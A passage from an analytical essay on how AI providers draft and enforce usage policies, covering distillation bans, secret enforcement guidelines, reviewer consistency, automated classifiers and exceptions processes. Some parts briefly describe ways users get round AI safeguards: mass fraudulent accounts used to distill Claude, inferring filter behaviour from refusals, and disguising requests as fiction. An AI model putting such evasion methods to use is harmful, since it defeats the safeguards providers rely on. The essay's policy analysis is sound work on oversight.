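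The 2011 experiments are evidence that standards can curb aggressive readings rather than only change the excuses, because the officers' decisions changed. But the tax practitioners readily exploited vague wording, and so did the experienced auditors whom Hackenbrack and Nelson studied in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (1996). When those auditors had a reason to allow a client's aggressive method, they justified it by how they interpreted the standard. Incentives may even reverse the effect of precision. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2019) reviews evidence that managers use exact rules to structure deals in their own interest, and examines how far this depends on whether their incentives are short-term or long-term. With long-term incentives, more precise standards were associated with decisions that lowered current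 income.

A standard plausibly restrains people who expect someone else to examine their decision, because they can't be sure that person will accept their interpretation. A developer who classifies her own product and never hears from the provider doesn't have that worry, so a vague clause may mostly change how she documents her decision.

### OpenAI's clause on training other models

A version of the orphan subsidiary problem arises in AI providers' rules on distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training a secondary model on an original model's outputs so that it learns the same abilities. The technique is ordinary and cheap. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Providers object when others distill their models to build rivals.

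In its March 2023 terms, OpenAI told users not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). By November 2026, that ban had grown into a section of about 200 words. The table shows what a company might have argued under the short version, how OpenAI answers that argument now, and a case that remains unclear.

| Argument under the short ban | What the 2026 clause adds | Case still in doubt |
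|---|---|---|
| We trained on our own answers and only had OpenAI's model score them | Labels, scores, rankings, preferences, rewards and corrections all count | A team tests two finished models with OpenAI's help and releases the better one |
| OpenAI's model only wrote the marking guide | Rubrics, training tasks and practice environments count | Somebody turns tests for ordinary software into training tasks years later |
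| We only used it to choose which documents to keep | Selecting, filtering and validating training data count | A library removes duplicates from an archive that many people use, including AI developers |
| We sell data and don't develop models | The ban covers work for others, even by someone who doesn't train the model | A freelancer labels pictures without knowing what her client will do with them |
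| We collected the outputs for another purpose | The ban covers outputs from product use or evaluation that someone later uses or supplies for training | A newspaper licenses its archive, which contains summaries that ChatGPT wrote |

Most of these arguments were weak even under the old wording. A score is an output, so a company that trains on scores is using output to develop a model. OpenAI has a fair case for calling the new text a clarification. The data seller had the best argument because it doesn't develop a model, and the new clause probably extends the ban to cover it.

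In another respect, the new clause is narrower. Suppose an engineer at a rival company asks ChatGPT to speed up the program that trains the rival's model. The 2023 wording covered her because she is using output to develop a competing model. The new clause covers training material and training signals, and her program is neither. The older, broader ban may still apply to her, though, because it was in the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, its contract for business customers, and OpenAI says that existing agreements continue to apply.

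OpenAI also replaced "compete" with "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its models or services, so developers can no longer defend a free model by arguing that it competes with nobody. But the new wording creates a difficulty for a hospital that pays OpenAI to summarize patients' notes and then trains a small model on 50,000 of the summaries to do the work itself. Although the hospital will never sell the model, it intends the model as a substitute for OpenAI's service.

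The 2025 services agreement has a "Permitted Exception" that might help. It lets customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services, and to build models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute those models. A hospital model that separates urgent notes from routine ones would qualify. A model that writes summaries would qualify only if the hospital built it by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's. If the hospital shared its sorting model with an outside clinic, it would lose the exception and again have to argue about what counts as a substitute.

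The newspaper is in a more awkward position because it may not know which paragraphs ChatGPT wrote. The clause applies to outputs "later used or supplied" for training, and the publisher would be supplying them under a licence. To be safe, it would have to search years of articles for ChatGPT's text, even though its reporters used the tool properly. OpenAI could fix this by excluding text that a customer publishes for ordinary readers, but a data seller would then have a reason to set up a website to qualify for the exclusion.

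OpenAI says it has the ban because training on its outputs can transfer abilities without the safeguards that should go with them. This reason doesn't settle the hospital's case. A program that summarizes notes is hardly dangerous, which suggests allowing it, but the word "substitutes" suggests forbidding it. The reason also fits the rest of the clause loosely. The ban applies even to a rival with stronger safeguards than OpenAI's, yet it seems not to cover a dangerous specialist model that nobody would use in place of ChatGPT.

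Anthropic's rule is a single line that forbids customers to "use outputs to train an AI model" without its prior authorization, and gives scraping and distillation as examples. The rule applies whatever the model is for, so the hospital can quickly tell that it must ask first. So must a student who wants to train a toy model on 100 poems by Claude. The rule covers far more harmless projects than OpenAI's does and leaves Anthropic to decide which of them may go ahead. It is also less clear about people who help with training but don't do it themselves. A data seller could argue that it uses Claude's outputs to make a data set and that its client does the training. Anthropic could reply that the line is part of a list of ways to abuse its platform, and that the list isn't exhaustive. OpenAI's rule doesn't leave room for the seller's argument.

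Neither text will do much to stop someone who doesn't care about complying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. People who open that many fake accounts are not relying on a favorable interpretation of the word "train". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The wording matters for companies that want to be able to say they followed the policy, such as data sellers with well-known clients and startups whose investors will read their contracts.

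### Four remedies and their costs

A drafter who expects creative compliance can state the purpose of a clause and tell reviewers to read the wording in its light. British company law has a strong version of this rule, under which accounts must give "a true and fair view" and directors must depart from a specific accounting rule if following it would produce a misleading picture. This matches how ordinary people judge such cases. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable for violating a law's perceived intention even when that person has not broken its letter.

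The drawback is that a user who has followed the wording can still be found in violation. Schauer (1988) argued in *Formalism* that the language of a rule can restrict the people who apply it, and sometimes should. His argument is especially strong against an AI provider, which would be interpreting its own statement of purpose. As a compromise, reviewers could use the purpose immediately to excuse a harmless user who broke the wording, but would have to give a warning before using it against someone who followed the wording. The provider also has to state its real purpose, or reviewers will reach results it doesn't want.

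Under an anti-avoidance clause, if several companies split a forbidden project among themselves to escape a rule, the provider might treat their work as one project. OpenAI has done something similar on a small scale by covering work "through someone acting on your behalf". Intent is hard to prove, though, because people can invent innocent reasons for the arrangement.

British judges ran into this after the *Ramsay* case, in which they looked through a circle of loans and share sales that a taxpayer had used to create an artificial loss. They said the deals had "no business purpose" and were "all over by lunch". Advisers responded with schemes that took longer, left some room for a different outcome, and had a business purpose recorded in the minutes. The tax authority was so afraid of losing a badly chosen case that it made inspectors get central clearance before relying on *Ramsay*.

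The drafter can instead keep the exact rule and add a broader standard for cases the rule misses. Montana did this when it posted numerical speed limits but still required drivers to be prudent. British accounting regulators did it by requiring companies to report the substance of a transaction as well as its legal form. This took them nine years and four drafts because critics found the principle too vague. Companies also demanded guidance on how it would apply, and some then treated its examples as new rules to work around.

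When McBarnet wrote in 2001, the panel that enforced British accounting rules had used the duty only once, against a small company, and had never used the "true and fair" requirement to stop creative compliance. Its chairman thought the powers "draconian", and a defeat in court might have encouraged other companies. An AI provider has much less to fear from courts and can close an account itself, so it is more likely to use a residual standard too often. Overuse would hurt careful developers most, because staying within the exact limit would no longer protect them. The provider can reduce the damage by promising anyone who stays within the exact rule a warning and time to change before any penalty.

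Finally, a provider can rewrite the rule whenever it sees a new trick, much faster than a parliament could, and the new text can be as exact as the old. But the next trick will be designed around the new text, as happened when bonuses moved from shares to wine. Honest customers also have to keep rereading the policy.

Contracts also delay a provider's policy changes. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement promised at least 30 days' notice of any update that OpenAI judged to affect customers materially. OpenAI announced its new training clause on October 21, 2026, exactly 30 days before it took effect. The agreement also said that a new policy generally did not apply to order forms already signed, unless the update was needed to comply with the law or concerned a new feature. A company that signed for a year in January could therefore have kept the old wording and its loophole until the following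 January.

### Conduct rules and decision rules

A provider might try to prevent users from gaming its exact wording by publishing a general clause and keeping the precise rule private. The classic discussion of this is *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), by the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen. He imagined a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears only conduct rules, which tell people how to behave, and officials hear only decision rules, which tell them how to judge those who misbehave. Dan-Cohen called this "acoustic separation".

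The separation is useful when leniency would weaken the rule if people knew about it. For example, courts sometimes excuse a person who committed a crime under threat. If everyone could count on that excuse, some people might give in to threats they could have resisted. In the imaginary society, the public would hear that threats are no excuse, while judges would hear that they sometimes are. Real societies can't separate the two audiences completely, but Dan-Cohen thought that some messages still reach officials more clearly than the public, such as when courts give an ordinary word a technical meaning.

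An AI provider can separate its two audiences more easily than a court can, because it doesn't have to publish its enforcement guidelines. Suppose a policy forbids attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and an unpublished guideline tells reviewers to warn people twice before suspending them. If users knew this, some would try twice, expecting only a warning each time. Keeping the guideline secret discourages such attempts, and a user who makes one foolish request still gets more lenient treatment than the policy led her to expect.

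Secrecy is much harder to defend when the hidden rule is stricter than the public one. If reviewers treat any story that mentions a real weapon as "weapons development", a novelist can lose her account for breaking a rule she could not read. Lawyers call such rules secret law. Even secret leniency can be unfair, because a large customer with a contact at the company may learn about it while everyone else follows the published policy.

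American freedom of information law lets agencies withhold guidelines for law enforcement investigations if publishing them could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. The same test would work quite well for deciding which of its guidelines a provider should publish. Publishing the number of suspicious requests that triggers a review would mainly help someone who plans to stay just below it. But a guideline explaining that a partial insurance payment doesn't count as a favorable decision would mainly help insurers who want to comply.

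Some guidelines help both honest users and people trying to evade the rules. A novelist can learn from a definition of "weapons development" that her work is allowed, but a dishonest user can learn from the same definition how to make a request look like fiction. An Australian review of business taxation called for clarity about that country's general anti-avoidance rule "without mapping the minefield", which McBarnet thought merely restated the problem. Keeping the details secret also offers limited protection, since people can work out roughly what an automated filter blocks from the requests it refuses.

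### Two partial releases

In April 2018, Facebook published the internal guidelines that its reviewers used to apply its community standards. The company said it wanted people to understand where it drew the line on difficult questions, and wanted outside comments to improve the rules. The release showed that a company with more than two billion users could publish rules in this detail and keep enforcing them. It doesn't clearly show whether publication helps evaders, because determined evaders could already read the many leaked training documents that *The Guardian* published in 2017, and because Facebook expanded its appeals process when it released the guidelines.

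The release was also less complete than it looked. In December 2018 *The New York Times* reported on more than 1,400 pages of rulebooks, leaked by a Facebook employee, that covered political speech in many countries. Someone who had studied the public guidelines would still not have known what rules reviewers were given for her country.

A later case showed that keeping rules secret can also hurt the company. In 2017 Facebook wrote an internal exception that let people discuss the prison conditions of individuals it classed as dangerous. It lost track of the exception in 2018 while moving to a new review system, and reviewers went on removing such posts. Facebook noticed only after its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its decisions, took up a case about a post on the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. The Board decided the case in 2021. If the exception had been public,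 users whose posts were removed could have quoted it to Facebook right away.

OpenAI was more open about what it left out when it released a set of teen-safety policies in March 2026, stating that they did not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), the policies are prompts (written instructions for a model) that cover six kinds of risk, including dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI prepared them with outside groups such as Common Sense Media and offered them to developers as a starting point.

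A developer can use this text in her own product, so it is more useful to her than another page of general principles. But she can't tell from it whether OpenAI would reach the same decision. For example, one of the six policies covers "romantic or violent roleplay", while the section on teenagers in OpenAI's usage policy forbids "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". If her app lets sixteen-year-olds write a story about a first kiss, the released policy may lead her to block something that the usage policy seems to allow. The unpublished rules might settle the question, and publishing that answer seems unlikely to help anyone evade them.

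OpenAI could also answer such questions one at a time. British tax officials used to get frequent requests for informal advice about "hypothetical" or "no-names" transactions. They disliked giving rulings that way because advisers could use each answer to design the next scheme, but the requests gave them valuable information about what advisers were planning. A provider that answered developers' questions would similarly learn what developers were planning, and it could publish the answers that helped honest customers more than evaders.

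## Keeping enforcement decisions consistent

Published answers to developers' questions are useful only if the next reviewer would have given the same answers. Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote the classic book on getting officials to treat similar cases alike, *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He accepted that police officers, prosecutors and parole boards need some discretion, but thought that most of them had far more than they needed. He wanted governments to confine, structure and check that discretion.

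An agency confines discretion by limiting what officials may decide, mainly through rules it writes as it learns from cases. It structures discretion by controlling how officials decide within those limits, for example by requiring them to record their findings, give reasons and follow earlier decisions. It checks discretion by having someone else review their decisions.

An AI provider could confine its reviewers' discretion by letting only a senior colleague close a business customer's account. It could structure their work with a form on which they quote the offending message, name the clause and explain why no exclusion applies. It could check their decisions by having a second reviewer decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision. Davis wanted agencies to do most of this publicly, but the method also works inside a company that keeps some of its guidelines private.

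In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why written instructions are not enough. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy through their routine decisions. They have too many clients, too little time and conflicting goals, so they invent shortcuts, and the public experiences the sum of those shortcuts as the policy. Content reviewers work under similar pressure. Suppose a reviewer gets through her queue by reading only the last ten messages of each conversation. A novelist who explained her plot only in the first message is then more likely to lose her account than one who keeps repeating it, even though nobody at the company decided to treat them differently.

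### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

Davis's first step seems to call for more, narrower rules. Nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States suggest this can backfire. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards, including requirements for a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. By 1986 American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to check, and most had over a thousand once state rules were included. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, recall being embarrassed by the Australian standards when describing them to American regulators, because they assumed no two inspectors would apply them alike.

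They tested this in 50 Australian homes. A government team and an experienced nurse working alone inspected each home at the same time and, without conferring, rated it on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The team and the nurse gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of the homes. For the total scores, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. American researchers had also compared two teams' inspections of the same home, and found much less agreement.

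| American study | Homes | Time between inspections | How far the two teams' findings overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the problems that either cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first team had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the problems that either cited |

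These figures exaggerate the gap, because the Australian percentages include agreement that a home was doing well, while the American ones count only problems. Suppose the Wisconsin teams checked 500 rules in each of the 20 homes, for a total of 10,000 ratings. They cited 437 problems between them and agreed on about 35, so they disagreed on about 402 ratings. They would then have agreed on about 96% of ratings by the Australian measure.

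Easy "met" ratings don't fully explain the Australian result, though. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes got a "met", and the inspectors were no more likely to agree on good ratings than on bad ones. A more serious difficulty is that the best American result came from the one study in which both teams visited together, as they did in Australia. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also tested agreement only within two states, and they suspected that inspectors from different states would often disagree. The evidence shows that hundreds of precise rules had not made American inspectors consistent, but not how much more reliable the Australian standards were.

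The researchers watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not keep so many rules in mind, so they relied on a few favorites. One inspector said her colleagues used 10 percent of the state rules repeatedly and never cited most of the others. Which rules they remembered depended on their training, so a pharmacist found drug problems and a nurse found nursing problems. They marked the remaining rules as met, often without reading them. One team thought a home's kitchen looked so bad that they had no time to examine it properly, so they gave the home full marks on food and left the problem to a dietician who came two weeks later.

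Inspectors also tended to notice a problem first and then look for a rule to cite. They could write up the same misuse of restraints as one violation or several, and could choose a rule with serious consequences or one with almost none. Each new rule gave them another option, so lawmakers who wanted to reduce inspectors' discretion had increased it.

Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss every one. They listed the evidence for and against each rating, went back for more if they had too little, and explained the result to the home's managers. Davis would have called this structuring. It also helped that 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. The small number of standards, which left time for discussion, therefore probably mattered more than their breadth.

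AI reviewers can have the same trouble with labels. Suppose someone uses Claude to run a fake local newspaper that invents a quotation from a candidate for mayor. Anthropic forbids this in three sections of its usage policy, which cover disinformation, deceptive campaigns and democratic processes. One reviewer may record one violation and another three, which matters if the company suspends people after their third. A provider can prevent this by counting one course of conduct as one violation, under the most serious clause that applies.

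A policy can be worded precisely and still be enforced consistently. A definition that settles a question reviewers already ask, such as whether a partial insurance payment counts as favorable, saves them work. The American system was so hard to apply because each inspector had to make so many separate findings.

### Judges in the same building

A broad standard alone does not make decisions consistent either. American law offers asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and leaves officials to decide whose fear is well founded. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who hear many claims before a judge does. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and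 an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer.

Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain gaps this large. TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* points out that immigration courts assign cases to their judges at random, so judges in the same court should have roughly similar records. The *Refugee Roulette* study is less convincing on why some judges granted asylum more often. Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, notes that the study linked judges' gender to their decisions without fully separating gender from earlier career.

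Taylor also reports that asylum officers had to conduct 18 interviews every two weeks and get a supervisor's approval for every decision. An agency can hardly check individual cases more closely, yet officers' grant rates in one office still ranged from 0% to 68%. A supervisor who reads one file at a time may find each decision reasonable and never notice that one officer refuses nearly everybody.

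A provider could find such an officer by assigning cases to its reviewers at random and comparing how often they suspend people. A fair comparison needs enough cases, because equally strict reviewers will differ by chance. If two reviewers each suspend people in 45% of cases on average, one could easily suspend 40 people in 100 cases and the other 50. A difference as large as the one in Miami would be obvious after 20 cases each.

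Ramji-Nogales and her coauthors recommended better training and stronger appeals, and rejected quotas. Judges need some independence from the government whose cases they hear, which limits how far anyone should push them to agree with one another. A provider can tell its reviewers how to decide, because they are ordinary employees. But a quota would still be a mistake, since a reviewer short of suspensions at the end of the month would have a reason to look for accounts to suspend.

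### The disability grid

The US Social Security Administration tried to make its disability decisions more consistent by adopting a precise rule. It pays disability benefits to people who can't do their old job or any other job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. Until 1978, labor market experts testified at individual hearings about which jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The agency then replaced most of this testimony with a set of tables known as the grid, which a judge uses to look up whether someone with the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience counts as disabled.

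Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. The judge found that she was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled work, but could still do light work. According to the grid, there were enough jobs for someone like her, so the judge denied her claim. An appeals court objected that nobody had named a specific job she could do.

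The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) upheld the grid by separating a claimant's abilities from the availability of jobs. Campbell was entitled to a hearing on what she could still do, because that depended on her own circumstances. Whether the economy had jobs for people with those abilities was the same question for everyone like her, with the same answer, so the agency could settle it once for all of them. The Court also noted that judges were to use the grid only where it described a claimant accurately, and were not to apply its age categories "mechanically in a borderline situation".

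Providers could divide their own work the same way. A provider can decide once, in its enforcement guidelines, whether a program that records keystrokes counts as a tool for monitoring devices. Reviewers still have to look into each case to find out whether the laptop's owner agreed to the recording. Asking every reviewer to decide the general question again wastes time and leads to different answers.

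Judges still disagreed after the grid was introduced. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning could differ by as much as 46 percentage points from one judge to another. Judges still had to decide what each claimant could do before they could use the grid. If Campbell's judge had found that she could do only sedentary work, she would have qualified as disabled under the same grid. An exact rule makes decisions consistent only to the extent that people agree on the facts they apply it to, as with the tax practitioners' numerical threshold.

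Checking decisions seems to have helped more. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that the differences between judges narrowed from 2007 to 2015, and that GAO attributed this to quality reviews and additional training. *The Search for Sound Vocational Evidence in Disability Adjudication* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review, says that the grid makes decisions more consistent but loses accuracy as the labor market changes, a problem Ehrlich and Posner would have predicted.

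### Cohen's kappa

A provider can measure how consistent its reviewers are by giving two of them the same cases and counting how often they agree. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers separately judge 100 borderline cases.

| | Second reviewer: violation | Second reviewer: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: violation | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| First reviewer: no violation | 15 | 40 | 55 |
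| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 70 cases, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. Each reviewer finds a violation 45% of the time. If both had assigned verdicts at random at that rate, they would both have found a violation in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of cases and no violation in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%, for a total agreement of 50.5%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960 that corrects for this. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

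κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement over chance, which is a poor basis for closing accounts. If the two teams of Wisconsin inspectors cited equal numbers of problems under the assumed 500 rules, their 96% agreement corresponds to an even lower kappa of about 0.13, because nearly all of that agreement was on rules that neither team cited.

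Kappa can also make a provider's enforcement look more consistent than it is. Suppose the provider adds 900 easy cases, such as requests for recipes, and both reviewers correctly find no violation in any of them. Agreement rises to 97% and kappa to about 0.65, although the reviewers still disagree on just as many hard cases. A provider should therefore keep a fixed set of borderline cases for this test and report how it chose them.

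The pattern of disagreement can help the provider decide how to respond. Here, each reviewer found a violation in 15 of the 30 split cases, so neither is stricter overall, but they differ about which cases are violations. If the first reviewer had found a violation in all 30, she would be the stricter one, and the provider could talk to her before rewriting the clause.

The provider should also ask both reviewers to explain each disagreement. In the Australian study, inspectors disagreed as often because of differences in the information they had collected as because of differences in how they read a standard. More exact wording can help only with the second kind of disagreement. If one reviewer read the whole conversation and the other read only the last ten messages, the provider needs to change how reviewers work.

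### Classifiers that read the policy

Automated systems now do much of this work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are Claude models, either prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Each detects a specific type of harm, and several can monitor a conversation at once. To find known images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists similar tools, along with reasoning models and blocklists, and says its staff may review what these systems flag.

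This arrangement avoids one of the American inspectors' problems, since adding a check for fraud doesn't make a separate malware classifier more likely to miss malware. But the classifiers' mistakes add up. If ten of them each wrongly flag a different 0.5% of harmless requests, together they flag 5%. A provider that adds a classifier for each new clause can become much stricter without meaning to.

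Classifiers also leave the choice of penalty largely open. OpenAI says that it considers legal requirements, the severity of a violation and any earlier violations, but it doesn't publish how much weight each gets. One user could get a warning and another a ban for doing the same thing. A small grid that sets penalties by severity and number of earlier violations would help, because a provider can decide in advance how to penalize, for example, a second minor violation.

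### Why a block is not a violation

Anthropic says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". For example, suppose one request in 1,000 breaks the policy, and the classifiers block 95% of those requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, they would block 95 that break the policy and 999 that don't. Only about 9% of the blocks would involve a violation, even though the classifiers judge about 99% of all requests correctly.

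A provider might reasonably accept those numbers for blocking, because a mistaken block delays a user by a few seconds, while a missed request could help someone attack a hospital's network. Suspending everyone who was blocked would be indefensible, because about ten of every eleven would have done nothing wrong. Blocking and suspension therefore need different thresholds, even when they enforce the same clause.

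Blocking a request and deciding that a user broke the policy also depend on different facts. A classifier has to act immediately, without access to a security tester's contract. Anthropic lets some testers apply for adjusted safeguards, which would make little sense if it treated every block as an accusation of misuse.

Repeated blocks are stronger evidence of bad intent than a single block, but not as strong as they seem. If a classifier mistakes one kind of harmless work for an attack, someone who does that work all day may be blocked 50 times for the same reason. A reviewer who treats these as 50 separate signs of bad intent will suspend the people whose work the classifier most often misclassifies.

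Conversely, an answer from the model does not mean that the policy permits the use. The model may never block someone who runs 200 accounts to praise a restaurant, because each review looks like an ordinary request for writing help. The provider can see the violation only by comparing the accounts.

### Whether models read a rule the same way

AI models, like people, can disagree about how to apply the same rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models judged whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic used to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including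 a requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each model departed from the usual answer in 13% of cases, independently of the others, all five would agree only about half the time. Many of the rules were also far vaguer than a typical usage policy clause. For example, it is hard to judge whether a reply about spreadsheets shows a desire to benefit humanity. The models are also well behind today's best. The study is good evidence that having a model apply a vague text doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it doesn't show how often current classifiers disagree about malware.

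The researchers then tried two remedies on the rules that had caused the most disagreement. The first was to tell all five models how to interpret a rule, using one of 12 instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, and another was to read it broadly, in line with its purpose. On the five rules tested, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction on interpretation. Different instructions helped with different rules.

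A provider can guide a classifier's discretion by adding a sentence or two to the prompt about how broadly to read the policy. Writing those instructions also makes the provider decide which reading it wants. Without instructions, the models in the study leaned toward broad readings, so a provider that leaves the question open may be enforcing its policy more strictly than its drafters intended.

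The second remedy was to have a model reword the rules. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where all the judges agree, to 1, where they split evenly. One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and scored 0.265. Disagreement fell to 0.027 when the rule was reworded to say that a reply must not "promote or condone" them. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. Judges can easily agree that a soup recipe doesn't promote torture, but they may disagree about whether it discourages it.

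The improvement came partly from changing the rule. A neutral description of medieval torture breaks the original wording, at least on a strict reading, but complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions did not think the meaning had changed substantially, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the new wording matches what the rulemaker intended. They also tested the rewording on only one model, which followed the 12 instructions in turn, so they did not show that it would make different models' decisions more consistent. Most usage policy clauses are already prohibitions, so providers have less to gain from this change.

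Disagreement between models matters even to a provider that uses one model for all its decisions, because the provider may get different decisions when it upgrades. If the new model applies "needless" a little more broadly than the old one, people will lose accounts for conversations that were acceptable the week before, even though the policy hasn't changed. Before switching, the provider could run both models on the fixed set of borderline cases to see how many decisions would change.

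### Consistent and wrong

These measurements don't show whether the decisions are right. Capowski (1983), in *Accuracy and Consistency in Categorical Decision-Making*, an early study of the disability grid, imagines an agency that grants benefits to every Black applicant. Its decisions would be highly consistent, but whether any particular applicant was disabled would be a matter of chance.

Classifiers increase the danger of consistent but wrong decisions because they can repeat one mistake for every user. For example, Anthropic forbids requests for methods of restricting food in connection with eating disorders. A classifier that flagged every question about cutting carbohydrates would be perfectly consistent, but it would block thousands of people with diabetes. Human reviewers would probably make different mistakes, and the company could at least tell from their disagreements that something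 was wrong.

To test whether reviewers and classifiers decide correctly, a provider needs answers to compare their decisions with. The people who drafted a clause could supply these by deciding the borderline cases themselves and writing down their reasons, much as Diver proposed for measuring congruence. If the drafters can't agree, the provider never decided what the clause was for, and more reviewer training won't help. Successful appeals can reveal other errors, but only in decisions that users contest.

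Pursuing consistency can even penalize people for being right. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe an evaluation in New York in which inspectors had to judge from a patient's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector went to watch the patient's care and saw that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the resulting disagreement to her doing more than her instructions required. The same could happen to a content reviewer who followed a link in a suspicious conversation and found the public page where a company invites researchers to attack its website. Her verdict would differ from the classifier's and from that of a colleague who had read only the conversation, which would lower the team's kappa. The provider should change the other two verdicts to match hers and have reviewers check such links.

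## Approvals and exceptions

A sound rule, applied consistently, can still be wrong for an unusual customer. Suppose a hospital laboratory wants Claude's help to find out how a bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic. In the weapons section of its usage policy, Anthropic forbids testing biological agents to "adjust or optimize" their resistance to medical countermeasures. The laboratory isn't building a weapon, but it may have to breed resistant bacteria. A reviewer could refuse the request. She could also stretch the wording to allow it, but that would make the clause harder to enforce against the next applicant. An exception avoids both problems if the company can decide fairly who gets one.

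### A radio station after sunset

A dispute about radio led American courts to work out what a fair exceptions process requires. WAIT, a Chicago station, broadcast on 820 kilohertz and had to shut down at sunset. AM signals travel much farther at night, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved that frequency after dark for stations in Texas that could reach remote areas with no station of their own. To stay on air at night, WAIT proposed an antenna that would point its signal away from those areas. The FCC returned the application as unacceptable because the plan would break its rules.

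The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the FCC in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (Leventhal, 1969). Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that the FCC couldn't refuse a waiver because the applicant accepted that the rule was valid and admitted that it would otherwise break it, since this is true of everyone who asks for a waiver. An applicant has to give specific facts that set its case apart. If it does, the agency must take a "hard look" at the request and give reasons for its answer. The agency may grant waivers only under a relevant standard, which it should preferably publish as a rule and must at least explain in published decisions.

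Leventhal also thought a limited "safety valve" helps an agency enforce a rule more strictly. Officials who can't excuse a hard case openly are likely to do it quietly, by not enforcing the rule or reading it loosely.

Judge Danaher dissented because he thought the FCC had already looked hard enough at the request. He wrote that the new signal would interfere with reception across some 70,700 square miles where about 2.2 million people lived, and that Chicago already had more than 25 AM stations. After the remand, the FCC gave its reasons and again refused WAIT the waiver, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in 1972.

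A year after the first ruling, the same court made clear in *Industrial Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission* that applicants can't use waiver requests to reargue the rule. They have to show that their arguments differ substantially from those the agency considered when it wrote the rule. An AI provider could adopt this test by asking each applicant for an exception what the policy's drafter failed to consider.

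Treating like cases alike is hard when granting exceptions, because each exception can justify the next. A dispute that reached the D.C. Circuit (2015) concerned an FCC rule that gave some applicants a preference if they would bring a first or second radio service to at least 10% of the people they reached. One applicant fell short and asked for a waiver. FCC staff refused, partly because the Commission had recently turned down an applicant at 9.33%, or about 25,000 people. If it had granted that earlier request, an applicant at 9.2% would have had a good argument too, and the threshold would soon have been 9% in practice.

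People can also challenge waivers an agency has granted to someone else. Judge Starr wrote the opinion in one such case, about a temporary waiver that let Fox acquire television stations despite the FCC's limits on owning several kinds of media. An AI developer can't challenge an exception that OpenAI grants to a competitor, and will probably never hear of it.

These doctrines bind public agencies, and a private company may give its customers different terms. But a provider that ignores the doctrines will have the same trouble as the FCC. Applicants won't understand why it refused them, and reviewers won't know what their colleagues recently granted.

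### OpenAI's approvals since 2021

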